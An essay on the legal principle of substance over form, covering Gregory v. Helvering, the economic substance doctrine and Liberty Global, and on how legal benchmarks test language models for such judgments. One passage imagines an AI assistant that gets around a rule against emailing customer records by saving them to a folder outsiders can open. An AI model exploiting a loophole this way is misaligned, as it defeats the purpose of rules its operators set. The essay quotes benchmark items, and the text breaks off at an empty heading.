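# Whether Language Models Can Apply Substance-over-Form Judgments

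## What a substance-over-form judgment requires

Substance over form is the legal principle that a court may judge an arrangement by its real effects and purpose rather than its labels or legal form. Judges apply it when someone has followed the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose. Tax law has the longest record of such cases, because a clever arrangement can be worth millions, but courts reason similarly about loans, dismissals and voting rights. The principle is now also relevant to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They read contracts, help with tax returns and carry out tasks under written rules, and in all of this work it can matter whether an arrangement is what its documents call it.

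### Gregory v. Helvering

In the leading American case, Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which in 1928 held 1,000 shares of another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. United Mortgage could have given her the shares as a dividend, but then she would have owed a much larger tax.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) describes what Gregory did instead. On September 18 she had a new company, Averill, formed in Delaware. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its stock to Gregory. On September 24 Averill dissolved and distributed its only assets, the Monitor shares, to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45, and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

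The Revenue Act of 1928 let a shareholder receive stock free of tax under a "plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization to include a transfer by one corporation of part of its assets to another, if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United Mortgage transferred part of its assets to Averill, and its sole stockholder, Gregory, controlled Averill immediately afterwards. The transfer met every element of the definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, ruled for Gregory.

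The Supreme Court accepted all of those facts. The Justices agreed that Averill was a valid corporation and that Gregory had followed the terms of the definition. They also agreed that taxpayers may lawfully arrange to pay less tax, or none, and that a tax motive does not disqualify a genuine reorganization. The remaining question was whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". They held that a reorganization means a reorganization of corporate business, and Averill had no business and lasted six days. They called the whole undertaking "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization" and held that she owed the tax.

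The Court in *Gregory* put the taxpayer's motive aside and looked at what had happened, so reading the case as one about bad motive is a mistake. If Gregory had moved a working business into Averill with the same hope of saving tax, the reasoning suggests that she would have won. The appeals judge Learned Hand (1934) had already ruled against her in *Helvering v. Gregory*, on the ground that facts can fit the dictionary definition of each word in a statute and still fall outside what the sentence means.

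### The doctrines that grew out of it

Lawyers have since developed several tools for this job. The bluntest is to find that an arrangement is a sham, meaning that its documents describe something that did not happen or has no real effect. For example, the documents may record a loan that nobody made, or the money may have moved but returned indirectly to where it started.

The economic substance doctrine is the American tax version in its most developed form. Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. A transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

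- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

Before 2010 the appeals courts disagreed about how the two parts of the test fit together. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Judge Jones, 2025) recounts that some courts required both, some accepted either, and some weighed them among other factors. Congress also restricted an old defence, that the transaction had a chance of profit. A taxpayer who argues this must show that the chance is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026) traces this provision to arguments that relied on remote and unlikely profits.

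The US Tax Court applied this test in *Patel*. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies, known as captives, that he or his family owned. His medical businesses paid them premiums and deducted the payments. Over four years the premiums totaled just over $4.5 million. Commercial insurers covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year, and Patel kept those policies too. About half of each premium went into a shared pool, and much of that money flowed back within a year. The court found no meaningful change in economic position. As evidence of his purpose, the court had an email in which Patel's assistant asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", a question that customers of real insurers do not usually ask.

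Under the step transaction doctrine, a court treats formally separate but connected steps as one transaction. American courts have used three tests to decide when to do this. The narrowest is the binding commitment test, under which a court combines the steps if the taxpayer, when taking the first step, was already legally obliged to take the later ones. Under the mutual interdependence test, a court asks whether the early steps would have been pointless without the rest. The end result test is the broadest, since it covers any steps that the parties planned from the start as means to a single outcome.

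The choice of test can decide a case. The binding commitment test might well have missed Gregory's plan, because she owned Averill and nobody needed a contract to make it dissolve. The other two tests would have caught it. The same three tests can be used by a monitor (a model that reads the requests or actions of a user or another AI and flags suspected misuse) to decide which requests belong together.

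British judges reach similar results by different reasoning. In *Ramsay* (1981), a farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme that produced a loss for tax purposes and a matching gain that was supposedly exempt. The House of Lords considered the scheme as a whole, rather than the loss alone, and found that it had produced neither a gain nor a loss. Judges in later cases describe the Ramsay approach as ordinary interpretation. The judge works out what the statute is meant to cover, takes a realistic view of the facts, and decides whether the statute applies to them. On that account, no special doctrine overrides the text, and some American judges would like to read section 7701(o) the same way.

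All of these tools are standards. A rule specifies in advance which facts decide the outcome, while a standard leaves the decider to weigh the circumstances. "Control immediately after the transfer" is a rule that anyone with the share register can apply. "A substantial purpose apart from tax" is a standard, and specifically an anti-abuse standard, which denies a benefit to arrangements that meet a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* describes American tax law as a mixture of rules and standards. Detailed rules let people calculate their tax and plan around it, while court-made doctrines can deny the benefits of a tax-motivated transaction that meets the literal requirements. The House committee behind the 2010 law explained that the mixture exists because no set of rules can prescribe the right result for every transaction that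 somebody might devise.

### The same reasoning outside tax

Many jurisdictions cap the interest on loans but not the price of a purchase, so a finance company may "buy" $70,000 of a shop's future takings for $50,000 and collect a fixed sum every day. New York courts look at who bears the risk. The deal is a purchase if the finance company loses its money when the takings stop. If the shop must pay regardless, the deal is a disguised loan, and the interest cap applies.

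An employer who may not dismiss a worker without good reason might instead cut her pay or make her days unbearable until she resigns. She was not dismissed on paper, but courts treat her resignation as a constructive dismissal if the employer's conduct was bad enough. This is an example of a constructive violation, which is conduct that counts as a breach because it has the effect of one, though it avoids the literal definition.

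A law can itself be written to hide its purpose. In 1910 Oklahoma adopted a literacy test for voters and exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1866, and their descendants. The exemption did not mention race. But the date fell before the Fifteenth Amendment, which in 1870 barred states from denying the vote on account of race, so hardly any Black Oklahomans could have qualified. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915) the Supreme Court struck down the exemption, finding that the 1866 date had no purpose except to evade the Amendment.

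An AI system can comply with a rule in form only, just as a taxpayer can. Suppose a company tells an AI assistant never to email customer records to outsiders, and the assistant saves the records in a folder that outsiders can open. The assistant has sent no email, but it has found a loophole, a course of action that complies with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Models may also help enforce rules as circumvention detectors, flagging arrangements that comply with a rule in form but violate it in substance. The Shelter Check proposal, for instance, would have AI search tax law for shelters before taxpayers exploit them.

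### Four abilities

The cases so far call on four abilities, and someone could have one without the others.

In most opinions, the first step is to find the rule's purpose, which is rarely written next to the rule. In *Gregory* the Justices drew it from the phrase "plan of reorganization" in a neighbouring subsection, and in *Guinn* from a date. A reader will fail at this step if they take every provision to mean only its own words, or if they invent a purpose broad enough to condemn anything.

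A judge who looks past labels to effects works much like a bookkeeper, tracing where the money and the risk go. Patel's payments were called "premiums", and the companies that received them issued written policies. But the buyer wanted a high price and had a stake on both sides of the deal, which showed that the arrangement was not really insurance.

A substance-over-form judgment requires deciding which steps to judge together. Each step Gregory took in September 1928 was lawful and ordinary by itself, since people form companies, move shares into them and wind them up. Only the sequence was objectionable. But joining steps can go too far, because almost any two events in the life of a business are connected somehow.

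The hardest part is telling abuse from permitted planning. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), a savings association exchanged one set of mortgage interests for another of about the same value, purely to book a tax loss. The exchange resembled *Gregory* in its tax motive and small economic effect, but the Supreme Court allowed the deduction. In 2010, Congress's tax staff listed "basic business transactions" that the economic substance doctrine was not meant to disturb. The law firm Proskauer gives examples from the list, such as the choice between debt and equity, which many companies make for tax reasons alone. A model that had learned to treat clever tax planning as abuse would do well on *Gregory* but badly on all of these permitted cases.

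### Where judges disagree

Experts disagree on the answers to substance-over-form questions, so whether a model could reproduce those answers is not the only doubt. The clearest recent example is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided 2–1 on April 21, 2026.

Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company, owned most of Telenet, a Belgian operator, through a chain of subsidiaries. In 2018 it planned to sell the stake to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Its advisers had spotted a mismatch in the 2017 tax law. An American company owed a current tax on certain earnings of a foreign subsidiary only if it still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the year. But if it sold the subsidiary, it could treat the gain as a dividend, up to the subsidiary's accumulated earnings, and deduct that dividend.

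The company's plan, called Project Soy, had four steps, which took four days in December. The first three rearranged Telenet's capital and legal form, which generated $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes. The fourth was the sale, on December 28. Telenet then had enough earnings for the whole gain to be treated as a deductible dividend, and because the sale came before the end of the year, the earnings themselves escaped the current tax. Liberty Global sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

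Concessions by both sides narrowed the case to whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant. The government did not argue that Project Soy broke any mechanical provision of the tax code. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and Congress told courts to decide relevance as though it had never passed the subsection.

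The trial court had treated the word "relevant" as adding nothing, reasoning that the doctrine is relevant whenever a transaction fails the two-part test. Five months before the appeal was decided, the Tax Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Patel*. Jones wrote that relevance is a separate question that comes before the two-part test, and that courts should answer it by looking at where earlier judges had applied the doctrine. Earlier judges had applied it to insurance schemes like Patel's, so he lost anyway. The opinion did not set a fixed test for other kinds of case.

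The Tenth Circuit majority called the argument over a separate threshold "a red herring". In its view, the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend, and Liberty Global had never tried to show that Congress intended this one. The majority also insisted on judging Project Soy as a whole. Otherwise, advisers could protect any plan by adding a harmless step to it.

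Judge Eid, in dissent, would apply the doctrine only where the statute uses a term that depends on economic reality or motive, such as "loss", "indebtedness" or, in *Gregory*, "reorganization". The date on which a company sells a subsidiary involves no such term, and *Cottage Savings* had left the timing of gains and losses to the taxpayer. Eid's sharpest point is that the government would have taxed the supposedly artificial earnings as real if the sale had come after the last day of the year, so it is hard to see how they could be artificial on December 28 and real on December 31.

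That is a good question about the individual steps, and the majority doesn't answer it very directly. The majority objects to the combination, and there the dissent is weaker, since nobody in the case argued that Congress wanted the combined result. Eid answers that this does not matter. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), another appeals court upheld a family's use of two tax-saving devices together while admitting that Congress might have allowed the pairing by oversight. The majority distinguished that case by saying that Congress had designed one of the devices to have no economic substance. The two sides therefore disagree less about what happened than about whether to judge the steps separately or together, and whether courts should fix a gap that Congress left.

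The dispute continues. On August 17 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case before all its judges, with three of the twelve in favour of rehearing. In its May decision in *Kadau*, the Tax Court still started from *Patel*'s threshold, though the taxpayers there had conceded it. The Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) backs the majority. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) complains that *Liberty Global*, *Patel* and a third case, *Otay*, have "exceeded and distorted" the words of section 7701(o), and that the result is starting to look like a general anti-avoidance rule, a broad power, never enacted by Congress, to cancel tax advantages. Business groups supporting the company warned of a "blank check" for the tax authority, according to Crowell's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. These criticisms should be treated with some caution,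 because Baker McKenzie filed a brief in the case for a business alliance, and large taxpayers gain from a narrow doctrine. But that interest does not invalidate the complaint about uncertainty. Davis Polk, another law firm, observes that the ruling offers no meaningful guidance on when the doctrine applies.

In *Otay*, two brothers had split up a Californian property business through an intricate series of partnership transactions, and the partnership claimed a deduction of nearly $714 million. According to RSM's *Tax Court Rejects $714M Basis Play in Otay* (2026), the court found that the partnership had miscalculated the deduction and, as an alternative ground, that the arrangement was a tax-driven sham under the older case law. It imposed no penalty because the partnership had reasonably relied on detailed opinions from several reputable firms, which had concluded that the arrangement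 worked.

### What this does to an answer key

A court's decision is the obvious answer key for testing a model on such cases, but it records only one tribunal's view on one date. Gregory, for example, won before the Board of Tax Appeals but lost in the two courts above it. A model that sides with Judge Eid on Project Soy may have understood every step and adopted a theory of relevance that three federal appeals judges take seriously, so its answer doesn't show that it was misled by the labels.

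A detector's hit rate is the share of abusive arrangements that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent ones that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. The share of flags that are right also depends on how rare abuse is. If 20 of 1,000 arrangements are abusive, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 18 abusive arrangements and 98 of the 980 innocent ones, so fewer than one in six of its flags is right.

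Suppose four of the 20 resemble Project Soy, and a detector flags only the other 16. Its hit rate is 80% under the Tenth Circuit majority's key and 100% under Eid's, which labels those four innocent. A detector that flags all 20 has a 100% hit rate under both keys, and Eid's key adds only four false alarms among 984 innocent arrangements, or about 0.4%. When abuse is rare, a few disputed labels can change the hit rate a lot while barely changing the false-alarm rate.

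An examiner can make the test fairer by stating the governing law, so that the model applies *Patel*'s threshold or the Tenth Circuit's without having to guess which one the answer key uses. The examiner can also ask about undisputed matters, such as whether Liberty Global would have taken the first three steps without the fourth (it admitted that this was unlikely), and score the contested verdict separately. Neither change addresses the choice of cases. Tax authorities do not litigate ordinary dividends or routine borrowing, so reported decisions are likely to include many arrangements that looked suspicious enough to fight over and few that are plainly innocent. Testing a model on these decisions can give a fair idea of its hit rate, but a much poorer idea of how often it would accuse an ordinary taxpayer.

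## What legal-reasoning benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lets researchers score many models in the same way. Legal benchmarks now cover contracts, court procedure, statutes and tax. A high score is evidence of substance-over-form judgment only if the questions require a model to find a rule's purpose, look past labels, decide which steps belong together, or tell abuse from permitted planning. Most of the questions below require at most one of these abilities.

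### Asset sales that are really mergers

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) assembles 162 legal tasks, many written by lawyers, and tests 20 models on them. The task closest to substance over form concerns successor liability. A company that buys another company's assets does not normally take on its debts. Owners could thus escape a lawsuit by selling everything to a new company, carrying on the same business there, and leaving the old company with nothing for the claimants to collect. American courts therefore make exceptions. The buyer owes the debts if it agreed to take them on, if the seller made the sale to avoid them, if the sale was a "de facto merger", or if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.

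De facto merger and mere continuation are tests of substance. Courts can find a de facto merger even when the contract describes an asset purchase. They check whether the owners stayed the same, whether the seller closed down, whether the buyer took on the liabilities needed to keep the business running, and whether the managers, staff and premises carried over.

In two of the sample items, Big Pharma buys substantially all the assets of a drug developer, DW I, which then dissolves. Big Pharma keeps 70% of the staff, the two management teams overlap, and past users of DW I's drug sue Big Pharma for harm. The important difference is whether DW I's shareholders own stock in Big Pharma afterward. If they end up with an equivalent stake, the answer key lists both de facto merger and mere continuation. If they own none, it lists only mere continuation. This is close to a matched-pair test, since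 the substance changes while both deals are still labeled asset purchases.

GPT-4 scored 57.1 out of 100 at naming the exceptions, and Claude-1 scored 72.7. Guha and colleagues also graded the models' written reasoning, where GPT-4 got 19.1 for correctness, compared with more than 70 on every other task graded that way. Those models are now more than three years old, so the scores are out of date, and the design of the task matters more. Its categories overlap, and courts sometimes apply different ones to identical facts, so some "errors" may only be disagreements about which category to name. In the second Big Pharma item, for example, the key's answer is mere continuation, which typically requires overlapping stockholders. There are none, so the answer is right only under a looser variant based on staff, premises and product.

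One of the exceptions applies in each of the task's four printed samples, so none is an ordinary purchase in which the buyer owes nothing. The task tests whether a model can look past a label, but these samples suggest it would not detect a model that wrongly classifies ordinary purchases as disguised mergers.

LegalBench also has a task built on decisions of the Tax Court of Canada, but it tests none of the four abilities because the model must not judge the case itself. The model reads an excerpt and reports whether the appeal was allowed, dismissed, or neither. In one sample the judge writes that the appeal "is dismissed, without costs", and the correct answer is "dismissed". If the excerpt gives only the background, the correct answer is "other", even where a good lawyer could guess the result. GPT-4 scored 98.9 on this task.

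### Labelling judges' arguments

LegalBench's two textualism tasks test whether a model can tell what kind of argument a judge is making. The model reads a paragraph from an appeals court and decides whether the court relied on a statute's plain meaning in one task, and on a dictionary in the other. In one sample, about whether the US government owes interest on a lawyer's fee, the judges write that they must enforce the provision "according to its terms", which the answer key counts as plain meaning. If a paragraph mentions the method only to criticise it, the correct answer is "no".

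Guha and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 84.7 on plain meaning and 93.9 on dictionaries, while Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller open model, scored 81.5 and 93.9. The most likely explanation for the smaller model's similar scores is that words in the paragraph, such as "dictionary", reveal most of the answer.

*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction with fewer obvious cues. Four law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as "formal" (the judge applies a rule mechanically), "grand" (the judge reads the law in light of its purpose and consequences) or neither. After weeks of practice, the students' agreement reached only 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also tested models on the simpler question of whether a paragraph interpreted a statute at all. GPT-4, working from a written description,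 found 89% of the interpretive paragraphs, but only 43% of the paragraphs it flagged were interpretive. LEGAL-BERT, a small older model trained on the students' labels, found 81%, and 73% of the paragraphs it flagged were interpretive.

In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) trained models on 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. Legal experts had sorted the arguments into eight types, including linguistic arguments (based on a law's wording) and teleological ones (based on its purpose). The best model scored 77.5 out of 100 at naming the type, on a version of the F1 score, which combines the share of each type's arguments that the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The researchers wanted to test whether Czech judges are as formalistic as scholars often claim, and their results suggest otherwise. A model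 that labels arguments fairly well is very useful for this sort of research.

Labelling an argument is much easier than making one. Koref and colleagues illustrate formalism with a statute that allows 15 days for an appeal. A party files on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital. Suppose the judge accepts the appeal and writes that the deadline exists to keep cases moving and that one day's delay did no harm. A model can label that sentence as an argument from purpose without assessing whether the argument is good.

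Deadlines also exist so that the winning side can rely on the judgment, and that purpose favours rejecting the appeal. The judge had to choose between the purposes, and decide how broadly to state the chosen one and whether it was strong enough to override the number 15. Someone who labels the finished paragraph makes none of these choices. Recognising an argument from purpose is probably necessary for finding a rule's purpose, but it is only a small part of it.

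### Tax statutes as computer programs

The best-known tax benchmark is SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, a set of 376 invented cases about nine sections of the US tax code. OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4's reasoning when it launched the model. In one case, Alice and Bob marry in 2012 and separate under a decree of divorce in September 2017. The model must say whether section 7703(a)(2), which treats people separated by such a decree as unmarried, applies to Alice for 2018, and the correct answer is that it does. In 100 of the cases, the answer is an amount of tax. In one of these, a couple with incomes of $324,311 and $414,231 file jointly, and the answer key lists their tax as $259,487.

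Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, ran newer models on those 100 cases and accepted only answers that were right to the dollar. Given the statutes and the facts in plain English, GPT-4.1 solved 48, o3 solved 56, DeepSeek-R1 solved 74 and GPT-5 solved 76.

They then tried splitting the work between a language model and a logic program written in Prolog, a language in which programmers state rules and facts rather than instructions. Each provision becomes a rule whose conclusion holds if its conditions are met. The facts of the case become statements such as "Alice and Bob married on this date". A user enters a query, such as the amount of Alice's tax, and the Prolog engine works backwards from it, checking which rules could supply the answer and whether their conditions are met. The same program always gives the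 same answer, and an auditor can follow every step.

The results depended on whether the model or an expert translated the statutes into code. When o3 translated both the statutes and the facts, it solved 75 cases, got 15 wrong and produced no usable answer in 10. GPT-5 did worse this way than in plain English, with 53 solved and 34 unanswered. In another version, the models received an expert's translation of the statutes and five similar cases already worked out, and only had to translate the new facts. GPT-4.1 then solved 87 cases and GPT-5 solved 86.

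A program of this kind captures the form of a statute exactly but leaves out any test of purpose, for two reasons. SARA's creators edited its statutes to make them, as Jurayj and colleagues put it, "self-contained and unambiguous", and nobody needs a statute's purpose to interpret unambiguous text. More generally, a program can use only the facts that its author provided for, and SARA's Prolog provides for 61 kinds of fact.

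The Prolog version of the rule about separated couples roughly treats a person as unmarried for a year if a decree of divorce or separation was in force at the end of that year. Suppose a couple divorces every December and remarries every January because two single people would owe less tax. The program treats them as unmarried every year, which is correct under the rule's wording. A court might call the divorces shams because the couple never meant to separate, but the program has no way to represent that intent.

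A programmer could add a condition that the divorce must have a substantial purpose apart from tax, but somebody would first have to enter whether the condition was true, which is the judgment the court has to make. *Gregory* presents the same problem. The statutory definition of a reorganization is easy to translate into code, and Gregory's plan met it. A solver limited to that definition would reach the result that the Supreme Court rejected, and a more accurate solver would reach it more reliably.

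Translation into code can still expose gaps in a statute. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, studied section 121, which exempts some of the gain when people sell their home. In one example, a husband who has lived in his house since 1996 marries in January 1999 and sells it a year later because his wife's job has moved. The statute applies a reduced limit to such couples but refers to two possible limits, "whichever is applicable", without specifying which applies. One reading exempts up to $500,000 and the other $375,000. GPT-4o detected the conflict under only one of three prompting strategies, while a Prolog program containing both readings detected it reliably. The program could not determine which reading was correct, but the tax authority settled the question by regulation, in favour of adding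 up each spouse's separate limit.

Yadamsuren and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who argues that courts create confusion when they apply substance-over-form doctrines to provisions that are purely formal. Judge Eid's dissent in *Liberty Global* rests on a similar idea. On that view, the December divorces might stand, because marital status on a given date is a formal matter, and the program's answer would be right. So omitting purpose is a defect only where the law has a purpose test, and judges disagree about where it does.

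### Korean penalties and German exams

Korean law adds a penalty to the tax of people who fail to file or pay properly, but excuses anyone with a "justifiable reason". The statute does not define the phrase, so courts decide case by case. *Taxation Perspectives from Large Language Models* (Choi, Suh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLAT, a benchmark built from 100 such decisions. The taxpayer had a justifiable reason in half of them. The model reads the facts and both sides' arguments, then judges whether the penalty was lawful or answers that it doesn't know.

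Even judges find this standard hard to apply. The Asia Business Daily's *Supplying Works of Art Mistakenly Treated as VAT-Exempt* reports a July 2025 Korean Supreme Court ruling on a supplier who wrongly treated artworks as exempt from value-added tax. The lower court called this mere ignorance of the law, which is no excuse. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should first have examined how the parties made their contract and what they understood it to mean.

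The best PLAT scores, 0.79 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overstate the models' accuracy. Choi and colleagues call the measure F1, but they compute it unusually, by combining the share of answers that were right with the share of questions the model answered. On average o3 answered every question and got 65% right. Answering every question by coin toss would score about 0.67. When the researchers removed the "don't know" option, the models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 68%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a set split evenly between two answers.

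Choi and colleagues also sorted the cases into 36 easy ones, which a settled rule decides, and 64 hard ones, which depend on the taxpayer's circumstances. Of the questions it answered, GPT-4o got 83% right on the easy cases and 32% on the hard ones. This contrast calls for some caution because they sorted the cases after studying which ones an earlier batch of models, including GPT-4o, had got wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the hard cases than on the easy ones. GPT-4o's 32% is well below chance on a question with two possible answers, which suggests that it consistently leaned toward the wrong one. Choi and colleagues observed that models tended to apply rules strictly where the judges had made allowances.

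PLAT cannot establish that these models favour text over purpose. In a penalty case the strict rule supports the tax authority, so a model that follows the text gives the same answers as one that sides with the government. An avoidance case such as *Gregory* would distinguish the two. The text there favoured the taxpayer, so a model that follows the text would rule for her, while one that sides with the government would rule against her.

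PLAT offers some evidence of a gap between recognising an argument and making one. In another version of the test, models chose among four answers, two "lawful" and two "unlawful", each with a reason. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 84%, even though guessing would now be right only 25% of the time. Choi and colleagues checked that superficial cues did not explain the rise. Apparently the models could often recognise the court's reasoning when they saw it, including in cases where they could not reach the court's decision unaided.

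Of the benchmarks discussed so far, PLAT comes closest to testing whether a model can tell abuse from permitted conduct, because it requires weighing circumstances under an open standard. But that standard excuses mistakes and hardship, and a taxpayer who misunderstood a form is in a very different position from one who paid advisers to design a transaction around it.

The German benchmark, SteuerEx, tests a wider range of tax law with less emphasis on open standards. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *SteuerLLM*, used 115 questions from real university tax exams, worth 1,035.5 points. They broke each model solution into separate statements, such as the correct provision or the correct sum, and a language model awarded full or partial credit for each one. DeepSeek-R1 did best with 39% of the points, while the researchers' own specialised model got 28% and GPT-4o-mini got 22%. Students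 averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject. In the paper's results, DeepSeek-R1 beat the student average on the fundamentals of tax law, 62% to 57%, although the paper states that students outdid every model in every subject.

These scores are imprecise. When three people with a tax law background graded the same 20 statements, all three agreed on only three statements. The automated grader's marks tracked the average human marks fairly well, so the ranking of models is more trustworthy than any single mark. The selection of models is a bigger limitation, because the only proprietary model from a major lab was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best systems of 2025, let alone later ones.

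Wind and colleagues describe the exams used in SteuerEx as tests of statutory citation, structured argument and arithmetic. Germany has a general anti-abuse rule, section 42 of its Fiscal Code, but only three of the 115 questions come from the exams on that code. A good score on SteuerEx would mainly show that a model can apply detailed rules and explain itself in the way examiners expect.

### What the questions leave out

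Cases decided under general anti-avoidance rules are the obvious source for a better test, but none of the developers discussed here describes a benchmark as built on them. New tax benchmarks continue to appear, including *TaxPraBen* (2026), which covers tax practice in China. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) is the nearest to an exception, as it tests models on actual tax-minimisation strategies. The same three researchers helped create SARA and proposed Shelter Check.

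None of these benchmarks tests the third ability, deciding which steps to judge together. In every one, somebody has already gathered the relevant facts into a single question. The Big Pharma item puts the sale, the dissolution and the rehired staff in one paragraph, so the reader only has to weigh them. An auditor would find the same events months apart in different files, among hundreds of unrelated transactions.

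High scores on the existing tests still matter, because recognizing that an arrangement satisfies a rule's words but defeats its purpose requires first establishing that it satisfies the words. In tax, that can take a long chain of definitions and calculations. A model that solves 76 or 87 of 100 SARA problems can do much of this work, at least on simplified statutes, and newer models can probably do more. But even a perfect score would not show whether a model that finds every condition met would stop there, as the Prolog engine does, or go on to examine why a company with no business existed for six days.

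## Experiments that set a rule's text against its purpose

Researchers test whether a reader looks beyond a rule's wording by writing short stories in which somebody follows the text but defeats its purpose, or breaks the text but serves its purpose. They then ask the reader whether that person broke the rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave such stories to 13 language models in five experiments, and to 115 people for comparison.

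### The dog, the monkey and the parrot

In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and four kinds of customer then arrive. Some of the stories come from earlier research on people, *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023). Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories to match them.

| What the customer does | Published story | New story |
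|---|---|---|
| Breaks the words and defeats the purpose | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
| Breaks only the words | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Defeats only the purpose | Bill brings his naughty monkey | Paula brings her squawking parrot |
| Does neither | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh takes a friend to lunch |

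Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the customer broke the rule. Joe and Steve are easy cases. Derek and Bill are more informative because the rule's words and purpose point to different answers. Bill is in roughly Evelyn Gregory's position, since he complies with the words but still disturbs the other customers in the way the rule was meant to prevent. Derek breaks the words without defeating the purpose, so a reader who excuses him narrows the rule, whereas a reader who faults Bill extends it.

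This crossed design lets researchers measure separately how much weight a reader gives to text and to purpose. The text weight is the average rise in the rating when the customer breaks the rule's wording, with purpose held constant. A perfectly literal reader, who answers 7 for any dog and 1 for everything else, has a text weight of 6 and a purpose weight of 0. The purpose weight is harder to interpret because it rises whether a reader excuses Derek, condemns Bill, or does some of each. Condemning Bill is the judgment that matters for tax avoidance.

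### Testing for memorisation

Earlier experiments had found models close to people on similar questions. Murthy and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that models could distinguish someone who openly breaks a rule from someone who exploits a loophole in it. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (2024), by Almeida and colleagues, found high correlations between models' and people's answers, but also that the models tended to exaggerate effects seen in people. Those models are now obsolete. The test materials had also been on the web before the models were trained, so the models might have been repeating answers from their training data.

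The new stories address that problem. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B judged either the published set or the new one, with 240 runs per model. Each set had 16 stories, four for each of four rules: no dogs in the restaurant, no vehicles in the park, no shoes indoors and no shooting wild animals. The new stories went online after May 2024, the latest training cutoff among the four models.

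Both a rule's text and its purpose affected the ratings given by people and by all four models, on the published stories and the new ones. Violating the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points on the published stories and 2.78 on the new ones. The models' text weights ranged from 3.08 to 4.2 on the published stories and from 2.62 to 3.54 on the new ones. Their purpose weights rose from 1.7–2.56 on the published stories to 2.43–3.19 on the new ones.

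Something about the new stories made people read them less literally than the old ones, and the models shifted in the same direction. Nunes and colleagues had designed the two sets to match and had predicted, before collecting any data, that text and purpose would each carry the same weight in both. It is hard to see how memorised answers to the old stories could have produced this unexpected shift, so it is good evidence against simple copying.

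The evidence for the human half of the comparison is weak, though. The drop in the weight people gave to a rule's text was barely statistically significant and explained less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings. Nunes and colleagues report no matching rise in the weight people gave to the rule's purpose.

A model could also have memorised something subtler, a template for such puzzles, and filled in the new animal. Paula's parrot closely resembles Bill's monkey, and "no vehicles in the park" has been a stock example in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) used a harder test on moral questions, changing a few words of published items so that the meaning changed too. People rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to free the wrongfully convicted, while the models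 rated the two about equally. Those models were old or small, so current models may not fail this way. The method is still the right way to check for a memorised template, but the new dog stories do not use it, because they change the details and keep the same answer.

### How close the match is

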